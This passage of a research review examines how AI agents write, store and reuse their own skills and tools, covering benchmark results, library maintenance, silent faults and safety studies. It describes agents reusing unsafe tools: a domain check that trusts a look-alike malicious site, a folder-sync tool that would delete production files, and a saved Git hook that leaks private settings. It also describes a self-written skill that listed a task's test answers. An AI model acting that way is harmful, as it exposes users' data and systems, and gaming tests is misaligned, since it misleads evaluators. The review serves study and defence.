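Some skills also presented mistakes as fact. In a task that involved calculating an object's mass from a 3D scan, the self-written skill listed the coordinates as millimetres and converted them, which made the answer wrong by a factor of 1,000. The human-written skill warned against this assumption. Ten days after the runs, the maintainers changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the requirement had left the choice of unit at least partly open.

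The clearest success was also poor evidence of reuse. In a task to fix a web page, the agent wrote its skill inside the sandbox used for grading. The skill named the faulty components and listed every page element that the tests checked, so it gave the answers to that task only.

In February, *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the benchmark, reported a milder result: self-written skills lowered the pass rate by an average of 1.3 points. That average covers five of the seven combinations of agent and model, because Gemini CLI didn't support the test. The individual changes ranged from −5.6 points for GPT-5.2 to +1.4 for Opus 4.6. The averages in the results table show a larger drop, from 24.3% to 21.0%, because only the first figure includes the two Gemini models.

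The earlier test was also easier. The agent wrote down useful procedures and then solved the task itself, so it didn't have to pass everything it knew to a fresh session through a file. The models and some of the tasks have also changed. The two results therefore don't show that newer models write worse skills.

### A finance study that separates instructions from tools

Bek, Bok and Sun (2026) tested skills on financial work such as building portfolios and checking company accounts in *Knowledge or Calculator?*. In the October study, eight models together made 5,280 attempts in each condition, and each answer was scored from 0 to 1. In the self-written condition, the agent had to write one to three documents, reload them and answer, all within 12 turns.

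| What the agent had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No skill | 0.366 |
| Documents it wrote itself | 0.371 |
| Human-written documents | 0.422 |
| Human-made tools | 0.561 |
| Human-written documents and human-made tools (the curated skill) | 0.528 |

The agents loaded their own documents in almost 98% of attempts, so disuse doesn't explain why the documents helped so little. Median token use doubled from about 20,000 to 40,000.

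The usual comparison, between 0.371 for self-written documents and 0.528 for the curated skill, is unfair to the agents. The curated skill included tested programs for the calculations, while the agents could write only documents. Against human-written documents alone, the gap shrinks from 0.157 to 0.051. Some of the remaining gap comes from information the agents lacked. In one subtask, the human-written document listed the four labels that the scoring program accepted, and agents scored 0.382 with it, compared with 0.055 with self-written documents.

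In a smaller follow-up with four models, Bek and colleagues no longer truncated long documents. Self-written documents then raised the score by 0.039, though human-written ones still beat them by 0.066. Neither experiment tested whether the agents could have written the calculation tools themselves, which would have been more useful to test because tools accounted for most of the benefit. Tools alone beat the full package, probably because reading the documents used some of the 12 turns, although the agents also accessed the tools differently in the two conditions.

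### When self-written skills helped

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE-Autoskill*, got a better result when they tested agents on 75 of the SkillsBench tasks. Their own agent, running on GPT-5.5, scored 46.95% without skills, 53.42% with skills it had written and 59.67% with human-written ones. Codex and Claude Code, running on the same model, gained 2.7 and 1.8 points from skills they had written.

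The agents in MUSE-Autoskill had much better feedback before they wrote a skill than the agents in SkillsBench, which had to describe how to do a task they hadn't done. MUSE-Autoskill first attempts the task, then turns the record of a successful run into a skill. If the skill comes with tests, MUSE-Autoskill runs them and revises the skill if they fail. Only 8% of its skills included tests, so most of the useful feedback probably came from the successful run.

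This method also limits which tasks get a skill. MUSE-Autoskill produced skills for 47 of the 75 tasks. Lin and colleagues counted the other 28 as zero, which is also what the agent had scored on them without skills. The agent averaged 74.92% on the 47 tasks, which works out to 46.95% across all 75.

Self-written skills therefore made the agent more reliable at the 47 tasks it could already do some of the time, raising its average on them from 74.92% to 85.24%, but didn't help with the 28 it couldn't do. Human-written skills raised the average on the 47 tasks less, to 81.17%, but the same arithmetic implies that they raised the average on the other 28 from zero to about 24%.

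The researchers also tested each skill on the task it came from, which they acknowledge may overstate the gains. They found no expected answers in the skills, but some contained file names, folders or numerical ranges from the original run. Such details help when the same task comes up again but could cause failures on a similar one. One skill's instructions for calibrating a heating controller suited the random noise in the original run, and the success rate fell from 80% to 20% even on the task it came from.

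This is evidence of repeated use on one task, not of reuse on a new one. Repeated use can still be valuable, because plenty of real work recurs with little change. Writing a skill took a median of 364,000 tokens, and using it saved about 80,000 per run compared with having no skill. On those rough figures, a skill saves more tokens than it took to write after about five uses.

The skills also helped another agent, Hermes, again with GPT-5.5. Its score on the same 47 tasks rose from 59.0% to 82.8%, compared with 64.3% with human-written skills. This shows that skills can transfer between agents, but because the tasks were the same, it doesn't show that they can transfer between tasks.

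A second benchmark, SkillLearnBench, has 100 instances of 20 tasks. MUSE-Autoskill scored 43% on it without skills, 48% with its own skills and 72% with human-written ones. Each instance ran once, so the five extra successes with its own skills could easily be due to chance.

### Merging and pruning a library

As a library grows, the right tool gets harder to find. In the office study by Mak and colleagues, the two models saved a total of seven scripts for the same chat service, so at least one model had four or more. *ToolLibGen* (2025) gives the example of two tools both named `get_root`, one for quadratic equations and one for trigonometric equations. A search for either is likely to return both.

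ToolLibGen turns a pile of small tools into an organized library:

1. A model reads questions with worked solutions and writes functions for the reusable steps. A second model tries to answer the original question with each function, and the first model revises any function that doesn't help.
2. The first model sorts the functions into a tree of topics, at most four levels deep. Physics might be near the top, for example, with kinematics further down.
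3. Within each topic, a coding agent plans how to combine related functions and then writes the merged code. Functions for finding a curve's slope and for analysing its roots might both become part of one polynomial tool.
4. A reviewing agent has the second model answer the original questions with the merged tools, and reports anything that no longer works. The code goes back for revision until it passes or reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

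The reviewing step exists because a single round of merging often left out functions. Functions can still be lost, since the published algorithm keeps the last version of the code even if it never passed.

To retrieve a tool, the model writes a sentence describing what it needs. ToolLibGen compares an embedding of that sentence with embeddings of the tools' names and descriptions, and shows the model the closest matches. The prompt includes a warning not to rely too much on these matches, because even the closest may be the wrong tool.

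ToolLibGen raised accuracy by an average of more than 5% to 10% over unmerged tool collections on the questions used to build its library. On new questions from a different dataset, the gain was just over 3%. The smaller gain is the better guide to reuse because the library was not built from those questions. MUSE-Autoskill's gains on its own source tasks are similarly hard to generalize. Like CRAFT, ToolLibGen depends on solved problems, in this case from science, mathematics and medicine.

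Merging leaves agents with fewer tools to choose from, but it may also make each tool harder to call. A merged tool has one entry point that accepts the inputs of all the functions it replaced, so an agent has more arguments to get wrong.

ToolLibGen removes duplicate tools but has no rule for dropping unused ones. MUSE-Autoskill merges overlapping skills and removes a skill from its active list if it keeps failing or goes unused. Its test results can't show whether this helps, because nearly every skill belonged to a single task, which left little to merge or prune. A rule based on use would also have to allow for tools that agents rarely need but can't easily rebuild. Of the 21 tools that Opus 4.8 made on TheAgentCompany, nine were never used in a later task, but some of them might have been used in a longer series of tasks.

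How well an agent maintains its skill library probably depends on the model, since *ContinualSkillBench* reports that stronger models benefit more reliably from maintaining their skills than weaker ones do. An agent can also adapt a copy of a skill to the task and leave the stored version unchanged. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, retrieving and adapting skills raised Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, from 57.7% to 65.5%. Adapting a skill worked well only when it was already relevant and reasonably good.

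## Faults that surface after a tool is stored

A tool that was good enough when an agent stored it can fail months later. A new caller may rely on something the tool never guaranteed, the system behind the tool may change, or a repair for one caller may break the tool for another. The lodging search could fail in all three ways:

| What changes | How the lodging search fails |
|---|---|
| The caller | The tool leaves out cleaning fees, which is fine for browsing. A new tool then uses its prices to approve bookings and approves some that are over budget |
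| The system behind the tool | The site starts sending prices per night instead of per stay, and the tool passes them on as totals |
| The tool | A repair adds the cleaning fee to every price. An older tool that already added the fee now counts it twice |

None of these failures produces an error message, and agents are bad at noticing faults without one. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment in which Kraishan deliberately put faults into tools, and agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors.

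### A domain check reused for a security decision

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested what happens when an agent writes a tool for a harmless task and later reuses it where security matters. In one example, a user wants a function that checks whether a web address falls within a given domain. The tool that the agent writes and stores works like this:

```python
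def in_domain(site, domain):
    return site.endswith(domain)
```

Here `site` is the part of the address that names the site, such as `www.example.com`, plus any port number. The tool only checks whether `site` ends with the domain.

In the second task, the user supplies a list of addresses, each with the domain it should belong to, and asks where to redirect any address that doesn't match. The tool accepts one of the addresses, `www.malicious_example.com`, because it ends with `example.com`, so the agent treats an unknown site as trusted.

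| Site | Is it part of `example.com`? | The tool's answer |
|---|---|---|
| `example.com` | Yes | Yes |
| `www.example.com` | Yes | Yes |
| `www.malicious_example.com` | No | Yes |
| `example.com.attacker.net` | No | No |
| `example.com:8080` | Yes | No, because the text ends with the port number |

A correct tool would remove the port, then check that the site's name equals the domain or ends with a dot followed by the domain. The code was wrong from the start, but ordinary addresses didn't reveal the fault, and a wrong answer did little damage until a security decision depended on it.

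Other tools in the study suited their first task and became dangerous only when reused for a second. One made a destination folder match its source by deleting any extra files, which a user had asked for in a test environment. The agent then chose the same tool to update a single database file in a production folder, where it would have deleted all the other configuration files. Another tool removed names and phone numbers from customer records. When the agent reused it on medical records, the tool left in postal codes, ages and hospital departments, which together can identify a patient.

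### How often agents store and reuse unsafe tools

The main experiment used 25 pairs of tasks, each built around a different security weakness. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool. The second was similar but potentially dangerous, such as unpacking an archive designed to overwrite a system file. Gemini 2.5 Pro read the record of the second task and judged whether the agent had acted safely. If the agent had not, Gemini also judged whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the agent used it.

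| Model | Unsafe second tasks | Unsafe tool | Safe tool, unsafe use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68% | 48% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 32% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 36% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 24% | 32% |
| Average | 65.5% | 34.5% | 31.0% |

The paper's introduction gives a rate of over 76%, but the table shows only the worst model reached 76%. One pair of tasks changes a model's rate by four points, so the ranking of the models means little. The split between the last two columns matters more, because in almost half of the unsafe cases the tool itself was sound and a scan of the code before storage would have missed them.

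These rates don't measure how much of the danger comes from reuse. Shao and colleagues don't report testing the agent on the second task without a stored tool, and fresh code might have had the same weaknesses. They also chose all the second tasks for their security risk, so the rates would be lower in ordinary work. They gave the judge examples of vulnerable code for each case, which may have made it stricter.

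Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) later counted faulty tools directly in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*. They had agents write tools that check whether another agent's actions are safe, then used a language model to look for ten categories of security weakness. The model found at least one weakness in more than 20% of new tools written with DeepSeek and GPT-4o, and the rate reached 50% for GPT-4o's tools for internet-connected devices. Having a separate agent audit and repair the tools before reuse cut the rate from 44.8% to 8.2% for DeepSeek's programming tools and from 15.9% to 1.9% for GPT-4o's finance tools. Some of that drop may reflect agreement between the auditing model and the evaluating model about what a weakness looks like.

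In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked that an agent with no saved skills completed their harmless tasks safely, a comparison the earlier study lacked. Any later harm in those tasks should therefore come from the skill library. Each agent worked through alternating groups of malicious and harmless tasks, saving skills as it went. It then did three harmless tasks in a new session, with only the library carried over.

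In one example, a user asks an agent for a Git hook, a script that the version-control program Git runs automatically at certain points. The hook sends private settings files to an outside address, and the user tells the agent to save it as the standard convention. Many tasks later, someone asks for the standard hooks, and the agent installs the leaking hook again.

One study tested 21 combinations of an agent and a method for writing skills. All 21 saved unsafe skills, and 15 of the combinations caused harm in a new session. This is only partial evidence about tools that agents make themselves, because the study tested skills and the harm began with malicious requests. Shao and colleagues found that agents also made unsafe tools after harmless requests.

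Mao and colleagues also tested a defence that works at two points. When an agent saves a skill, a model looks for unsafe passages and deletes or narrows them. When a later task needs a skill, the system ranks the candidates by usefulness minus risk and retires skills that have led to harm. With the agent OpenClaw, the defence reduced harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%. Shao and colleagues had proposed a similar pair of checks for tools but didn't test them.

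### What Amazon's tools revealed in production

Amazon's alarm tools have handled more than 5,000 production alarms. In that time they exposed three inconsistencies in the data they depend on, all of which Kujanpää and colleagues describe as older than the tools' discovery of them:

| Inconsistency | What the tool did | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| A field had one data type in the offline system and another in production | Stopped with an error | The same error on every run |
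| The procedure concerned events that were active now, but the data source reported a running total | Returned "true" too often | An unusually high share of positive verdicts |
| A data source switched from percentages (75) to decimals (0.75) without notice | Kept running on values in the wrong scale | A shift in the logged values |

The first problem, that the two systems used different types, had gone unnoticed because the agent used to write new code for each alarm. That code adapted to whichever type it found, so the agent still answered the alarm. A fixed tool accepts only one type and fails in the same place whenever it receives the other, which shows engineers where to look.

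The other two problems caused no error, so the logs were needed to find them. Every call records the tool's version, inputs and outputs, and a monitoring agent reviews these records in batches. Suppose a tool returns "true" when an error rate reaches 5%, and the source begins sending 0.075 where it used to send 7.5. The tool now returns "false" even for high error rates. A single log entry looks normal, but a batch shows thousands of values that are all a hundred times smaller than last week's. Because the code hasn't changed, the cause must be in the data or the warehouse. If an agent had written new code for each alarm, differences between programs could also have caused the shift.

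Offline evaluation can miss faults in a tool. The running-total tool passed its offline evaluation, and its fault appeared only in production use.

Kujanpää and colleagues don't report how long the faults lasted, how many alarms they affected, or how often the monitoring agent raised a false alarm. The monitoring agent's success probably also depends on how often the tool is called, since it would have very little to compare for a lodging tool used twice a month.

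### When servers change under an agent

Amazon controls both its tools and much of the data behind them. An agent that builds on other people's MCP servers has less control, and those servers often stop working or change. For *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked 1,869 hosted servers every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. They also compared published versions of 515 servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed or replaced another 22.1%.

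To measure the effect on agents, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 modify the code of 123 working servers in up to five rounds. Each round applied one of 11 kinds of change that they had seen in real servers, such as adding a tool, removing an argument or rewriting a description. The changes were supposed to preserve what the servers could already do. Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks with the original servers and with the versions from after three and five rounds. A language model scored how well they completed each task, from 1 to 10.

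| Model | Original | Three rounds | Five rounds | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| GPT-4o | 5.24 | 5.03 | 4.43 | −15.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% |

Adding a tool did the most harm (−0.96 points), and rewriting a tool's description did nearly as much (−0.81). Removing a tool had a much smaller effect (−0.13). These figures are rough because the researchers divided the effect equally among changes when several affected the same task.

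One task was to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. At first, the agent searched by city name, found all the trains and got a perfect score. The revised description of the ticket tool still allowed city names but mentioned another tool for looking up station codes. The agent then looked up the code for one station in each city, searched only between those two stations and missed the other trains, so its score fell to 5.

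Liu and colleagues conclude that changes to servers disrupt previously stable workflows. Their experiment doesn't quite test this, because the agents had no memory of the earlier versions. Each run began with the current list of tools, so the scores measure how hard each version was to use for the first time.

The original servers also had an advantage because the researchers wrote the tasks for them and kept only tasks that an agent could complete with them. A check on real version histories is consistent with this. GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 with current servers and 6.63 with *older* versions. If the tasks suit one version best, scores will fall with either newer or older versions.

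The benchmark doesn't test stored tools either, and the same changes would probably affect them differently. Additions and new wording are mainly a problem for agents that choose tools as they go. A saved script that searches for trains by city name would have kept working, because it doesn't depend on tool descriptions. Removals are mainly a problem for saved code. If the ticket tool disappeared, the script would fail, while an agent could look for a replacement.

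Giving GPT-5.4 a memory of past workflows raised its score on the most heavily changed servers from 6.24 to 6.71. The researchers report no score for the same agent on the original servers, so memory may simply have made it better at the tasks in general.

### Versions and regression tests

A caller can react to a changed tool only if it detects the change. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a survey of MCP servers, found that the registry doesn't keep versions of the tool definitions that clients depend on. It recommends that registries version each interface and show clients what has changed. Until then, an agent could save a copy of each definition its tools rely on and compare it with the current version.

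Many changes are harmless, though, and reporting all of them would make the few that matter easy to miss. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) presents SkillGuard, a system that extracts the assumptions a skill depends on, such as a particular address for a service, and checks only those. A skill may still work after a documentation page moves but break if the service does.

*Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* describes a 2026 system in which each accepted change to an agent's own tools becomes the next numbered version. Older versions stay on disk for people to inspect, but only the newest one runs, so every task gets a repair at once, along with any mistake in it. Amazon's engineers can return to an earlier version of a tool by changing a setting, but they haven't needed to yet, so the method is untested.

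Keeping old versions makes a bad repair reversible. Regression tests, which rerun calls that earlier tasks relied on, can stop a bad repair from reaching callers. Suppose an agent repairs the domain check by requiring the site's name to equal the domain exactly. The check now correctly rejects the look-alike address, but it also rejects `www.example.com`, which earlier callers needed. A saved test for that address would catch the mistake.

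There is little direct evidence on how much such tests help, and EvolveTool-Bench doesn't publish its regression results separately. The closest evidence comes from a second version of the defence by Mao and colleagues. The first version sometimes deleted steps that later harmless tasks needed. The second accepts a repaired skill only if it still works on a small set of harmless tasks, and otherwise sets the original aside. This version kept the completion rate in the new session within 1.3 points of the rate without any defence, and reduced harm by 16.0 points, compared with 17.3 for the first version. It also protected useful steps in two other ways, so the tests may account for only part of this result.

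Regression tests can also keep a fault in place. If the agent saved every past result as correct, the tests will list "true" as the right answer for the look-alike address, and the proper repair will fail them. Tests that use recorded data have a similar weakness. If the recordings contain percentages and the live source switches to decimals, the outdated tool will keep passing and a tool updated for decimals will fail. At least a few tests therefore need to call the live system.

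### Falling back to fresh code

When an exception makes Amazon's agent fall back to its own code for one step, it still uses tools for the other steps. Falling back requires the agent to be able to work without tools. Kujanpää and colleagues trained it with a random 25% of the tools unavailable in three-quarters of the examples and no tools available in the rest.

An agent running on Qwen3 32B handled 98.2% of 1,500 historical alarms correctly with its tools and 96.9% with all of them switched off. An agent trained without tools scored 97.2%, which is not significantly different from 96.9%. Switching off every tool therefore lowered accuracy by about 1.3 points and lost the time that tools save.

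Fallback helps only when a tool fails with an error. Of the three production faults, only the mismatched data type would have triggered it. The tools affected by the running total and the decimals returned ordinary verdicts, which gave the agent no sign of a fault.

A tool can turn some silent faults into errors by checking its assumptions. For example, a tool written for percentages could raise an exception if a large batch of readings contained nothing above 1. The check would sometimes be wrong, since real error rates can all be below 1%, but a false alarm would only make the agent write its own code. Someone still has to read the error logs, because if the agent's new code handles the changed format and gives the right answer, the fault in the stored tool can go unnoticed again.

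### Human approval

At Amazon, a repaired tool must pass its held-out tests and a manual review before going into production. A new version of the whole agent first runs on live alarms without affecting how they are handled, and people review any case where it disagrees with the current agent. Kujanpää and colleagues keep these steps because they can't guarantee that automatic checks will catch every failure. They don't report how many bad versions the reviewers stopped, so the benefit of the reviews is unknown.

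Reviewers also need to know how a change affects existing uses. According to *SkillLens* (2026), methods that automatically improve skills often keep no record of how the versions developed and can't show why a change made some cases worse. Developers then have to compare the versions themselves and decide whether the gains are worth the losses.

Approving new versions would not have prevented the failures that Shao and colleagues found, because neither the domain check nor the folder tool changed between the first task and the second. To catch them, a person or program would have to check the tool when an agent first uses it for a riskier purpose, such as deciding which sites to trust or changing files in production.
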